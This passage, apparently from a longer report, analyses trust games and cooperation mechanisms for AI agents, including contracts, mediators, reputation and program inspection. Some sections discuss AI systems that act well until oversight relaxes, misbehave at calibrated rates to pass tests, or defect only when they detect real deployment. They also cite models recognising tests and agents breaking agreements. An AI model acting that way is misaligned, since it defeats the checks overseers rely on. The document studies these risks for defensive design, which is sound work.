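Their model is a repeated game in which an agent must pay a cost ε to find out whether its partner cooperated. The trusting strategy works as follows:

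1. Cooperate in the first round, then copy the partner's previous action, paying ε each round to learn what it was.
2. Keep count of the cooperative actions found, minus the defections.
3. Once the count reaches a threshold θ, cooperate every round and check only with probability p.
4. If a check reveals a defection, return to step 1's copying and checking for the rest of the game.

In most of the simulations, θ was 3, p was 0.25 and games lasted 50 rounds on average. Mutual cooperation earned each agent 1 point a round. If each check takes away 0.25 points (ε = 0.25), an agent that checks every round loses 12.5 of its 50 points. Two trusting agents each make about 15 checks and lose 3.7 points.

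A partner could exploit this trust by cooperating until checks become rare and then defecting. Perret and colleagues include this strategy and compare it with an AI system that behaves well until its developers relax their oversight. With p = 0.25, such a partner defects about four times before a check exposes it. Even at the largest temptation in the model, 2 points a round, it earns about 10 points over 50 rounds, while two trusting agents earn about 46 each. If p falls to 0.04, it defects about 21 times and earns about 45 points, close to the 49 that two trusting agents would then each earn. Occasional checks can therefore deter exploitation in a long relationship, provided they aren't too rare.

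Perret and colleagues then let strategies spread by imitation in a population of 100. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trusting strategy was the most successful at intermediate checking costs, and adding it raised cooperation at every cost they tested. Adding it made little difference in the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best response to a cooperator. Once cooperation was established in that game, unconditional cooperators, which never checked and so avoided the checking cost, took over.

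Mistakes made the trusting strategy more useful. Two agents that copy each other's last action can keep retaliating for a long time after one accidental defection, but a trusting agent misses most accidents because it doesn't check every action. In the prisoner's dilemma, the strategy increased cooperation most when agents made mistakes in 2% to 3% of their actions. With mistakes, it also helped in the stag hunt. However, Perret and colleagues fixed θ and p in advance, and their agents could never regain trust after losing it.

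### Measuring checks in a trust game

An ordinary trust game can't measure this kind of trust because the investor learns what the trustee did as soon as the money comes back. The experimenter would have to pay returns into an account that the investor can't see until the end, give the investor a new $10 each round, and offer to reveal the latest return for a small fee, say 50 cents. The record for each round would then need to include:

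- the amount the investor sent
- whether the investor paid to check, and what the check cost
- the trustee's actual return, whether or not the investor saw it
- the partner's record as the investor knew it at that point

The main measure is how far the checking rate falls after a run of good results. A low rate alone isn't enough, since an investor who never checks may be indifferent or may not have understood the offer. The investor must also keep investing, because someone who sends nothing has nothing to check.

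Perret and colleagues cite a trust-game experiment in which people checked less when information cost money, and less in later rounds. The drop in later rounds may reflect growing trust or boredom, and in a language model a similar drop could also come from behaviour drifting as the prompt gets longer. Pairing the same investor with a trustee who has a mixed record would help separate these explanations, since only boredom or drift should reduce checking with that trustee. Another test is to replace a proven trustee with a stranger halfway through, because an investor whose trust depended on the first trustee's record should start checking again.

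The trustee's returns on unchecked rounds also matter. Suppose the trustee doesn't know when the investor checks, but can infer from the rules that checks become rarer after several good returns. A drop in its returns at that point would identify it as the exploiter in Perret and colleagues' model. The investor would miss most of those betrayals because it would rarely be checking by then.

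## Adding reputation, mediators and contracts

A designer who wants selfish agents to trust each other can change the rules of the game instead of the agents. Tewolde and colleagues test four such changes, which they call cooperation mechanisms: repeating the game, showing agents each other's past behaviour, letting them delegate to a mediator, and letting them sign contracts that move points between them. Each mechanism leaves the original actions available and creates no extra points. Selfish agents that trust and share under these mechanisms therefore do so because it has become the better choice for them.

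The examples below use CoopEval's trust game, in which both players choose at the same time. Both get 10 if the investor entrusts the $4 and the trustee shares, and both get 4 if neither cooperates.

### Delegating to a mediator

A mediator is a program that plays for anyone who delegates to it, following a rule that everyone knows in advance. In CoopEval, the rule depends only on how many players delegate, and the mediator plays the same action label for each player who does. For example, it might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and play the uncooperative action if only one does.

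| | Trustee shares | Trustee keeps everything | Trustee delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor entrusts the $4 | 10, 10 | 0, 20 | 0, 20 |
| Investor refuses | 6, 2 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Investor delegates | 6, 2 | 4, 4 | 10, 10 |

If the trustee delegates, the investor gets 10 by delegating, 4 by refusing and 0 by entrusting the money directly. If the investor delegates, the trustee gets 10 by delegating, 4 by keeping everything and 2 by sharing. Both delegating is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

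The mediator must cooperate only when both players delegate. If it also cooperated for a lone delegator, the trustee could let the investor delegate alone, keep everything and get a payoff of 20.

Delegating is never worse for the trustee than its other options, whatever the investor does. It can be worse for the investor, who gets 10 by entrusting the money directly to a trustee who shares anyway, but only 6 by delegating. To prevent this loss, the mediator would have to entrust the money to a trustee who shares and refuse one who doesn't, but it has no information about which kind it faces. Tewolde and colleagues note that no mediator of this kind can make delegation a safe choice for everyone in the trust game. A mediator can do so in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is the best reply to any partner who hasn't delegated.

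### Paying for cooperation

A contract in CoopEval sets a payment for each action label and takes effect only if both players sign it. For example, a contract could require anyone who plays the uncooperative action to pay the other player t points. If both players choose that action, the payments cancel.

| | Trustee shares | Trustee keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| Investor entrusts the $4 | 10, 10 | t, 20 − t |
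| Investor refuses | 6 − t, 2 + t | 4, 4 |

If the investor entrusts the money, the trustee earns more by sharing than by keeping everything when 10 > 20 − t, so t must be above 10. If t is 12, the trustee gets 10 by sharing and 8 by not sharing when the investor trusts, and 14 by sharing and 4 by not sharing when the investor refuses. The investor gets 10 by trusting and −6 by refusing when the trustee shares, and 12 by trusting and 4 by refusing when the trustee doesn't. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, and when both cooperate, neither has to pay t.

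With a smaller payment of t = 6, entrusting the money is still the investor's best choice, but the trustee gets 14 by keeping everything and only 10 by sharing. The trustee therefore keeps everything, and the investor ends with 6. This isn't betrayal, because the investor would have got only 4 if neither had cooperated. The pair also earns the same 20 points as under full cooperation, so the average score doesn't show which outcome occurred.

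A large payment makes the investor's choice a weaker measure of trust. At t = 12, an investor who entrusts the money gets at least 10, so investing mainly shows that the agent understood the contract. The contract also makes refusing risky, since an investor who refuses a sharing trustee ends with −6. A contract that named the roles could avoid this by making the trustee pay 11 points only if it kept everything after the investor entrusted the $4. The trustee would then get 9 by keeping everything and 10 by sharing, and an investor could refuse without a penalty. CoopEval's contracts can't include such a clause, because each payment depends only on the payer's own action.

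To test whether an agent responds to a contract, a designer can impose one and vary t. A selfish trustee that expects the investor to trust should keep everything at t = 9 and share at t = 11. A contract with t = 0 serves as a control for the extra text in the prompt. In CoopEval, by contrast, each player proposes a mediator or contract, the players vote for all the proposals they approve of, and a random draw breaks ties. They then decide whether to delegate to the winning mediator or sign the winning contract. A failure can come from a bad proposal, a bad vote or a bad final choice, so the designer should score each step separately.

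### Learning from past rounds

With repetition, the same two players meet again and see their last three rounds. The prompt gives an 80% chance of another round, which is above the 62.5% needed to give a selfish trustee a reason not to betray. Three visible rounds are also just enough for a simple punishment to deter betrayal. If the investor refuses to invest for as long as a betrayal is visible, the trustee loses 6 × (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512), or about 11.7 points on average, which is more than the 10 points it gains by betraying.

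Under reputation, players get a new partner each round and see that partner's recent record. Tewolde and colleagues test two versions. The simpler one shows each player's last three rounds. The fuller one also shows what the player's partners in those rounds had done before they met, and what those partners' own partners had done. This higher-order history should in principle help, because a trustee who sees a refusal in an investor's record needs the earlier trustee's record to tell whether the investor was punishing a cheat or refusing an honest partner.

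Their sample reputation prompt for the prisoner's dilemma lists actions and points but not roles. A record for a trust game should also include each player's role, because an agent that invests readily may still be a dishonest trustee.

### What the theorem guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove one theorem that covers all four mechanisms. It applies to any one-round game with a Nash equilibrium that is worse for every player than some other outcome. With a mediator or a contract, the players can reach the better outcome's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. They can also do so with repetition or the fuller reputation system if another round is likely enough. In the trust game, selfish players can therefore move from 4 points each to 10 each.

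The proof uses strategies in which everyone plays their part in the better outcome and returns to the old equilibrium if anyone deviates. For the simpler reputation system, and for any version that hides older rounds, the paper proves only a Nash equilibrium, which is a weaker guarantee. This weaker guarantee applies to the versions in the experiments, which have three visible rounds.

The theorem also doesn't rule out the bad outcome. A contract needs both signatures, so if the trustee won't sign, the investor's signature changes nothing. It is therefore still an equilibrium for both players to reject the contract and act selfishly. In the mediator's table, neither player gains by delegating alone if the other refuses or keeps everything. Experiments are needed to show whether language models reach the better equilibrium.

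### Results across four games and in the trust game

The experiment used the same six model setups as the baseline without mechanisms. Except under reputation, every combination of models played each game three times. Repeated games ran for a fixed 15 rounds, with each round weighted by the chance that a game with continuation probability δ = 0.8 would have reached it. The first three rounds therefore account for about half of the score, so the score measures early cooperation better than recovery after a betrayal.

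The second column below shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, averaged over the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma, a public goods game and the trust game. The last column uses the earlier formula, in which the average player gets 4 + 6q points if investors entrust the money in a fraction q of games. Contracts don't affect this calculation because they only move points between players.

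| Mechanism | Gain achieved, all four games | Average points, trust game | Investors who entrusted the $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 4.56 | 9% |
| Repetition | 59% | 9.31 | 89% |
| Reputation, simpler version | 32% | 8.00 | 67% |
| Reputation, fuller version | 23% | 6.55 | 43% |
| Mediation | 70% | 8.83 | 81% |
| Contracts | 80% | 8.67 | 78% |

Contracts did best overall, but repetition did best in the trust game. Repetition's pooled score is low because models achieved only about a third of the possible gain in the traveler's dilemma and the public goods game. A designer who relied on the pooled ranking would therefore wrongly conclude that contracts work best for trust between an investor and a trustee.

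The individual results come from small samples. Each ordered pair of models played the trust game three times per mechanism, so under mediation or contracts each model's average comes from 36 games, half of them as investor. Tewolde and colleagues therefore rely on aggregated results. In the trust game, mediation and contracts differ by only 0.17 points, too little to rank them when each average has a margin of error of about 0.1. Repetition's lead over mediation, about half a point, is more reliable.

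Both reputation systems also did better in the trust game than overall, but the fuller system did worse than the simpler one in both cases. Models expressed uncertainty about other players' intentions in 58% of the explanations they gave under reputation. Across the games, they cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet. In further tests on the prisoner's dilemma, models under reputation tended to cooperate more when another round was less likely, even though they then had less incentive to cooperate.

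### Why unequal roles may make contracts harder

The models usually designed good mediators. In the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, 80% to 89% of proposals made delegation by both players a Nash equilibrium. The models did less well with trust-game contracts. For most models, only 50% to 67% of proposals made cooperation by both players an equilibrium, compared with 83% for Claude. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of contract proposals met a stricter standard, under which cooperating is never the worse choice.

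The size of the payment may explain part of this. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players have the same incentive to defect, and a payment of 2 points is enough to make cooperation strictly better for each. In the trust game, a payment of 5 is enough to make investing the investor's best choice, but the trustee needs at least 10 to have no reason to keep everything, so a model that considers only the investor's incentives would propose too little.

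The investor and trustee may also prefer different contracts. With any whole-number payment t from 5 to 9, the investor should invest and the trustee should keep everything, which leaves the investor with t and the trustee with 20 − t. At t = 5, the trustee gets 15, more than the 10 it would get under a contract that made it share. The investor gets 5, more than the 4 it would get by not investing. A trustee could deliberately propose a weak contract, and the investor might accept it. The prisoner's dilemma has no such middle range, so its players have less to bargain over.

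This would fit the voting results. In most combinations of game and mechanism, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time, but contracts in the trust game were one of two exceptions. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), which tests language models in a bargaining task, also found that agents perform poorly in asymmetric settings. Neither result shows whether the models miscalculated or bargained. To find out, researchers could check whether trustees propose smaller payments than the other players do.

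### Reputation through gossip

CoopEval's reputation systems show agents a list of past actions and leave them to judge it. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), agents publish their own judgements instead. They play repeated rounds of the investment game, and no pair meets twice. After each round, each player posts a public message about the other, ranging from praise to harsh criticism.

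The table shows the average share of their resources that investors sent and the share of the tripled money that trustees returned when gossip was possible.

| Model | Sent without gossip | Sent with gossip | Returned with gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0% | 70% | 47% |
| GPT-4o mini | 39% | 47% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking | 20% | 42% | 45% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 32% | 25% |
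| Llama 4 Maverick | 19% | 24% | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1% | 15% | 6% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Investment rose in six of the eight models, but only three returned more than the one-third share that investors need to break even. Rounds without investment may have lowered the averages of some of the others. Results also varied widely across each model's five runs. For the thinking version of DeepSeek, the standard error of the amount sent was 19 percentage points.

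Gossip seems to work partly because agents learn from it how to interpret an action. In a simpler donation game, Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0, and cooperation fell sharply unless the agents knew which number was good. The comparison with CoopEval is loose, since the two studies used different models and the gossip experiment set the weight on future rewards at 0.99 instead of 0.8. As with the other mechanisms, gossip doesn't remove the bad equilibrium. If all agents ignore the messages and always act selfishly, no single agent gains by doing otherwise.

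### When users switch to better-paid models

Tewolde and colleagues also ran their simulation of users switching to models with higher payoffs with the mechanisms in place. The simulation uses replicator dynamics. It gives all models equal shares at the start and runs for 1,000 steps. Each step multiplies each model's share by e^(0.1 × its average payoff), then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

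Without a mechanism, the achieved gain across the four games fell from 7% to 2%. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to between 99% and 100%. The pattern was the same in the trust game, where final averages were 4.5 points without a mechanism, 9.99 with repetition and 10 with mediation or contracts. This analysis excludes reputation because its scores come from groups with changing partners rather than separate pairings.

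Exploiting other models also stops earning extra points once selection has removed those that were easy to exploit. Under contracts, the non-reasoning version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 10.94 points in the trust game against the original mix of models. Mutual cooperation earns only 10, so it gained the rest by exploiting its partners. After selection, it earned exactly 10.

The models don't improve in this simulation; only their shares change. The calculation reuses payoffs from the original matches, so it can magnify chance differences between small samples. If the payoffs enter the formula unscaled, a model that stays 0.1 points ahead of a rival for all 1,000 steps increases its share relative to that rival by a factor of about 22,000. The rise in cooperation is a more reliable result than which model wins.

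### Outside the benchmark

CoopEval enforces its contracts automatically. If enforcement were less reliable, contracts would need larger payments to deter betrayal. Suppose a trustee who breaks the contract has to pay t only with probability e. The expected payment, et, must exceed 10 to deter a selfish trustee. A payment of 12 is therefore enough only if enforcement succeeds more than 83% of the time, and a payment of 20 only if it succeeds more than half the time. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that language-model agents broke their agreements when doing so benefited them, and that they negotiated less valuable contracts than a simple rule-based program did.

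*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) later compared these four mechanisms with a fifth, telling models how similar they were to their partner. Six of nine models went from always defecting in the prisoner's dilemma at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%. But Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that supposedly came from random coin tosses. The study didn't include a trust game, and its theory covers only symmetric games, in which a similar partner can make the same choice. An investor and a trustee face different choices, so a designer would first have to define what similar behaviour means across the two roles.

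In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde says the CoopEval ranking compares particular implementations, and that other versions of the same mechanisms could overturn it. Reputation may have done badly because agents had no way to agree on what counts as good behaviour. Tewolde also suggests that contracts and mediators are easier to use because contracts spell out how incentives change, and mediators leave agents to decide only whether to delegate.

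Researchers will next test whether stronger agents exploit weaker ones under each mechanism, and whether the same rules help agents collude against outsiders. Tewolde proposes that designers publish a "mechanism card" for each system, with its requirements, formal guarantees, measured results and known failures. For a trust game, the card should list the investor's and trustee's payoffs separately.

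## Letting the investor inspect the trustee first

In the 1995 investment game, people had no way to find out what a stranger would do with their money. When the trustee is an AI agent, the investor can sometimes run a copy of the program or analyse its code before deciding whether to trust it. This takes time and computing power, so the investor also has to decide whether an inspection is worthwhile.

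Two papers work out what selfish players would do with this option. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, assume that inspection reveals the exact action the trustee will take. In the 2024 paper that contains the loan game, Kovařík and colleagues assume that it reveals only how likely each action is. In the loan game, inspection helps both players if it reveals the exact action, but neither player if it reveals only the probabilities.

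The examples below use the loan payoffs, in thousands of dollars, and an inspection costs the investor 2. Without inspection, the investor refuses and both players end with 0.

### When inspection reveals the exact action

After inspecting, the investor trusts a trustee that will cooperate and refuses one that will defect. Inspecting adds a third row to the payoff table, where each cell lists the investor's payoff first.

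| | Trustee cooperates | Trustee defects |
|---|---|---|
| Investor trusts blindly | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Investor refuses | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Investor inspects | 18, 20 | −2, 0 |

Reliable cooperation isn't stable here. If the trustee always cooperated, the investor would save the 2 by trusting without inspecting, and the trustee would then do better by defecting. In the cooperative equilibrium, both players randomise, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent.

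Let d be the probability that the trustee defects. Blind trust earns the investor 20(1 − d) − 100d on average, and inspecting earns 20(1 − d) − 2. These are equal when 100d = 2, so the trustee defects 2% of the time. Now let t be the probability that the investor trusts blindly rather than inspecting. A cooperating trustee gets 20 in either case, while a defecting one gets 100t on average. These are equal when t = 0.2, so the investor trusts blindly 20% of the time and inspects the other 80%.

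The investor earns 20 − 120 × 0.02 = 17.6 on average, and the trustee earns 20. A betrayal happens only when a defecting trustee meets an investor who trusts blindly, which occurs in 0.4% of games.

Making inspection cheaper doesn't change how often the investor inspects, but it makes the trustee defect less often. The investor inspects 80% of the time because that rate depends on the trustee's temptation, which the cost doesn't affect. At a cost of c, the trustee defects with probability c/100, and the investor earns 20 − 1.2c. Inspection therefore benefits the investor as long as it costs less than about 16.7. The 2023 paper proves a similar result for games in general. Between certain critical costs, the inspecting player's strategy can stay the same while the other player's changes in proportion to the cost. The paper gives an example with a profit of 25 each, a possible theft of 150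 and an inspection cost of 7. The trustee defects 7% of the time and the investor inspects five times in six. The investor earns 16.25 and the trustee earns 25.

In the earlier notation for the trustee's payoffs, the required inspection rate is (C − H)/(C − T), the same as the threshold for the continuation probability δ in a repeated game. In both cases, it is the minimum probability needed that a trustee who betrays will lose the investor's trust, either in the next round of the repeated game or in the current round with inspection.

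The option to inspect doesn't remove the bad equilibrium. If the trustee defects at least 90% of the time, inspection finds a cooperative trustee too rarely to cover its cost, so the investor refuses without inspecting.

### Which games inspection improves

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer define a class of generalised trust games to extend the result beyond the loan game. The definition depends on what would happen if the trustee could first publicly commit to one action and the investor then chose their best reply. A game belongs to the class if the outcome of the trustee's best commitment is always strictly better for both players than every Nash equilibrium of the original game. In the loan game, the trustee would commit to cooperating, the investor would trust, and both would get 20 instead of 0.

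They prove that if inspection is cheap enough, every such game has an equilibrium in which the investor sometimes inspects and both players do strictly better than in any equilibrium without inspection. The theorem requires that whenever two of the investor's replies are equally good for the investor, they are also equally good for the trustee.

CoopEval's trust game qualifies, since each player would get 10 instead of 4 if the trustee committed to sharing. Its prisoner's dilemma does not qualify, because a player who committed to cooperating would get 0 when the other player gave its best reply, which is to defect. Letting only one player inspect the other therefore does not solve the prisoner's dilemma.

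Inspection can help in a prisoner's dilemma if both programs can inspect each other, because each can then choose to cooperate only if the other will. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which each program receives only partial information about the other. In the paper's experiments, more information made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and led to more cooperation when successful programs spread. Inspecting doesn't lower a program's payoff in the paper's model, so the results don't show whether programs would give up some of their payoff to inspect.

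In other games, the ability to inspect can hurt both players. In an example from the 2023 paper, two people can start a business that earns each of them 100, and one of them then protects their share with a password. If the other can easily predict the exact password, they will steal the money. The person who sets the password foresees this and declines to start the business. An inspection that reveals only probabilities avoids the problem, because knowing that someone picks a password at random doesn't reveal the password.

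### When inspection reveals only probabilities

A program can make random choices after the investor has inspected it. Running a copy of a language model, for example, shows what it does with one set of random draws, but the real run may use different ones. With enough runs, the investor could learn how often the model cooperates but still not know what it will do this time.

Suppose the trustee chooses a program that cooperates with probability q, and inspection reveals q. If the investor then trusts it, the investor earns 20q − 100(1 − q) = 120q − 100 on average, before the cost of inspection. The trustee earns 20q + 100(1 − q) = 100 − 80q, so it can gain by making the program slightly less cooperative.

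| Program cooperates | Investor's gain from trusting | Gain after paying for inspection | Trustee's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| 99% | 18.8 | 16.8 | 20.8 |
| 90% | 8 | 6 | 28 |
| 85% | 2 | 0 | 32 |
| 5/6 (83.3%) | 0 | −2 | 33.3 |

An investor who has just inspected a 99% program will still trust it, because trusting earns 18.8 and refusing earns nothing. The same reasoning applies all the way down the table. At 85% the investor only just recovers the cost of inspecting, but the trustee can go lower still. Once the investor has paid the 2, refusing won't bring it back, so they will accept any program that cooperates at least as often as the break-even belief of 5/6. (The model assumes that the investor trusts when the two choices are equally good. Otherwise the trustee could just stay slightly above 5/6.)

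Inspection is now worthless. A program that cooperates more than 5/6 of the time earns the trustee less than one that cooperates exactly 5/6 of the time, whether the investor inspects or trusts blindly. An investor who inspects will refuse any program below 5/6, so a trustee who goes below it may as well always defect and hope for blind trust. The trustee therefore has only two programs worth sending, the 5/6 program and the one that always defects. The investor gains 0 from trusting the first and 0 from refusing the second, so inspecting always loses 2. The investor therefore never inspects, the trustee defects, and the investor refuses to trust, as in the original game.

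The investor's weakness is that it accepts anything at least as good as refusing. Both papers assume this, and the 2023 paper suggests dropping the assumption in later work. An AI investor might be able to follow a stricter rule. If it refuses any inspected program that cooperates less than 95% of the time, and the trustee knows this, the equilibrium resembles the one for exact actions. The trustee sends a 95% program with probability 0.98 and a defecting one otherwise, and the investor trusts without inspecting 24% of the time. The investor earns about 11.7 and the trustee about 24. The rule works only if the investor would refuse a 94% program even though trusting it would be profitable.

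### Adding a middle level of trust

Kovařík and colleagues (2024) make inspection useful in another way. They let the investor trust partially, for example by secretly registering the business in a place with higher taxes but safer banks, which lowers profits but limits how much the trustee can steal. The investor has three choices and the trustee has two, so this is a case of unequal granularity.

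| | Trustee cooperates | Trustee defects |
|---|---|---|
| Full trust | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Partial trust | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| Refusal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With a program that cooperates with probability q, full trust earns the investor 120q − 100 and partial trust earns 10q − 25(1 − q) = 35q − 25. Full trust is at least as good when

120q − 100 ≥ 35q − 25, or q ≥ 75/85

This switch point is 75/85, or about 88.2%. It follows from the formula in the appendix, which gives odds of 10 to 75 for defection against cooperation. The paper's introduction misprints the fraction as (100 − 25)/(20 − 10), which equals 7.5 and can't be a probability. Partial trust is better than refusal when q is above 25/35, or about 71.4%.

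The trustee can still lower the program's cooperation rate, but it now has a reason to stop at 75/85. A program at that rate earns the trustee 29.4 under full trust. If the rate were slightly lower, an investor who inspected would switch to partial trust, and the trustee would earn only about 11.8. At 75/85, the investor still gains 120 × 75/85 − 100 ≈ 5.9 from trusting, which is enough to pay for an inspection.

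In the new equilibrium, the trustee usually sends the 75/85 program but sometimes sends one that always defects. The investor either inspects or chooses partial trust without looking. Their average payoffs are:

| | 75/85 program | Program that always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Investor inspects | 3.9, 29.4 | −2, 0 |
| Investor trusts partially | 5.9, 11.8 | −25, 25 |

We can solve this game as before. Inspecting costs the investor 2 with either program and saves 25 when the program always defects. The investor is indifferent when that happens with probability 2/25, or 8%. If s is the probability of inspection, the trustee is indifferent when

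29.4s + 11.8(1 − s) = 25(1 − s)

With unrounded payoffs, this gives s = 9/29, or about 31%. The investor earns 0.92 × 5.88 − 2 ≈ 3.4 on average, and the trustee earns 25 × 20/29 ≈ 17.2.

Neither player can do better by switching to another option. Across both programs, the trustee defects about 19% of the time, so the investor would lose about 2.6 on average by trusting fully without inspecting. The trustee could send a program that cooperates just often enough to get partial trust after an inspection, but it would then earn only 14.3.

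Both players do better in this equilibrium than they would by never trading, but betrayal is much more common than when inspection reveals the exact action. The investor loses 25 in about 13% of games and 100 in about 3%, in addition to any inspection cost. The investor also gains only if inspection costs less than about 4.8, compared with 16.7 in the first case.

### What the middle level has to offer

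A middle option helps only if it reduces the investor's possible loss proportionally more than the possible gain. Full trust risks 100 to gain 20, a ratio of 5 to 1, while partial trust risks 25 to gain 10, or 2.5 to 1. Suppose partial trust instead paid both players 10 if the trustee cooperated, and paid the investor −50 and the trustee 50 if it betrayed. The ratio would then be 5 to 1 for both options. The investor would switch from full to partial trust and from partial trust to refusal at the same probability of cooperation, 5/6, and the trustee would lower its probability of cooperating to that level, as before.

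If the trustee in the investment game returns either half or nothing, sending $5 instead of $10 halves both the possible loss and the possible gain. Intermediate amounts can help a risk-averse investor, but they don't make inspection worthwhile for a risk-neutral one. To make it worthwhile, a designer who lets the investor choose an amount needs to attach some protection to smaller investments, such as a guarantee that the trustee can't take all of the money.

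The general theorem in the 2024 paper includes this condition and also requires the trustee's payoff from cooperating under full trust to be high enough compared with the other payoffs. Otherwise the trustee might accept partial trust and send a program that cooperates less often. The paper also proves that inspection can help when the players need to coordinate as well as trust each other.

The trustee's program must not know which level of trust the investor has chosen. If it did, it could cooperate at a different rate for each level, such as 5/6 of the time under full trust and never under partial trust. The investor would then gain 0 from full trust and lose 25 from partial trust, so partial trust would no longer protect them. Kovařík and colleagues prove that when the trustee sees the investor's choice before acting, revealing the trustee's probabilities can't create an equilibrium that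 is better for both players. The proof assumes that the trustee never picks a response when another would be better for both.

Gross and colleagues found that people who could see the investment were more likely to return half, so hiding it may reduce trust when trustees value reciprocity. But a selfish program uses the same information to exploit the investor. Designers who want to test inspection with partial trust should therefore keep the level of protection out of the trustee's prompt. They may also need to prevent the trustee from inferring it from the amount of money it receives.

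### When the inspection is wrong or its cost is uncertain

These calculations assume that the investor inspects the same program that later plays the game. Kovařík and colleagues (2023) warn that a trustee might share fake code or change the program after sharing it. An experimenter can prevent this by using one saved copy for both the inspection and the game, but an investor outside the laboratory may not be able to.

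Even an honest inspection can be wrong. Suppose inspection correctly predicts 90% of cooperations and 90% of defections. In the first loan game, the trustee then defects in about 4.3% of games and the investor inspects in 91%. The investor earns 14.8 instead of 17.6, and the trustee earns 18.2 instead of 20. If accuracy falls below 5/6, the trustee prefers to defect even when the investor always inspects, because inspection too often clears a defector or rejects a cooperator.

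Language models can already read other agents' code fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), both players exchange programs before the game, and the best models score above 85% on a benchmark that tests reasoning about such programs. That is slightly above 5/6, but models may be less accurate when a trustee writes code to mislead the investor.

The equilibria also depend on both players knowing what inspection costs. If the trustee thinks the cost is 5 when it is really 2, it will defect 5% of the time, and the investor will do best to inspect every time. If the error is reversed, the trustee will defect only 2% of the time, and the investor will do best to trust without inspecting.

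The 2024 paper notes that a trustee may be able to lower the cost of inspection by making its program easier to understand, or raise it by obscuring the program. In the first loan game, however, the trustee earns 20 whenever the cost is low enough for the cooperative equilibrium to exist. It therefore has little reason to lower the cost further, although the investor would gain 1.2 for every 1 saved.

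An AI investor may also stop inspecting when a trustee has behaved well for a while. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, tested something similar with six models in a cooperative escape-room game, where agents paid a coin to check a puzzle for themselves and a wrong password could be fatal. When one scripted teammate was always right, four of the models made about 60% to 85% fewer checks than the same models with no memory of earlier games. Claude Opus 4.6 made 4.9 checks per game without that memory and 1.3 with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, at 6.2 and 5.7.

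Checking less made sense with a teammate who gained nothing by being wrong, but in the loan game, a selfish trustee would defect once it expected the inspection rate to fall below 80%. The strategy that Perret and colleagues call trust carries the same risk, because it checks less after a run of good results. They list simulating an AI agent's source code among the forms of monitoring that can take a lot of resources.

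### Trustees that can tell a test from real play

Inspection by running a copy also assumes that the copy can't tell it is in a test. If it can, a selfish trustee will cooperate during the inspection and defect afterwards. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) analyses cases with and without this assumption. In the paper's example, a company runs an AI system on 1,000 tests, releases it only if it never misbehaves, and then uses it 10,000 times. A misaligned system gains 1 from each harmful act after release and nothing from behaving well.

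If this system can't distinguish tests from real use, its best strategy is to misbehave about once in 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it commits about ten harmful acts after release. So the tests catch most such systems and limit the damage done by the rest. If the system can always recognise a test, it passes all of them and misbehaves on every task after release.

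We can apply their formula to the loan game by replacing the inspection with trial runs and having the investor refuse after a single defection. A trustee facing one trial would defect with probability 37.5%. The probability falls to 16.7% with two trials, 6.3% with three, and zero with four. Four trials are enough because this trustee, unlike the misaligned system, also earns something by cooperating. But the investor must always run the trials and refuse after any defection, or the trustee will again have a reason to defect.

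A more realistic trustee might sometimes notice that a loan is real. Suppose that in 10% of real loans its program receives a sign that never appears in a test, such as a bank's confirmation of the transfer. A program that defects only when it receives that sign will pass every inspection but cooperate in just 90% of real loans. In the first loan game, this lowers the investor's equilibrium payoff from 17.6 to about 5.8. If the sign appears in more than about 15% of real loans, the investor does better by refusing to lend.

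More tests wouldn't expose this program, because it never defects in one. Kovařík and colleagues (2025) show that more tests can help when the clues reveal tests rather than real play. A trustee that sees no clue can then infer that it is probably in real play and defect. Some tests also contain no clue, so running more of them can catch the trustee defecting.

Current models can often tell tests from real use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, some from tests and some from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models scored highest in its family.

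That measures whether models can recognise a test, not whether they act differently when they do. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats these as separate questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. These results don't cover a trustee whose developer trained it to pass inspections.

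More realistic tests can be harder for an agent to recognize as tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared GPT-5.2 in real use, simulated use and traditional tests. On three measures of test awareness, rates in simulated use were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, while rates in traditional tests were much higher. An investor inspecting a trustee should therefore use tasks that look like the trustee's ordinary work, including any payment messages it would normally see.

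### Testing inspection with AI agents

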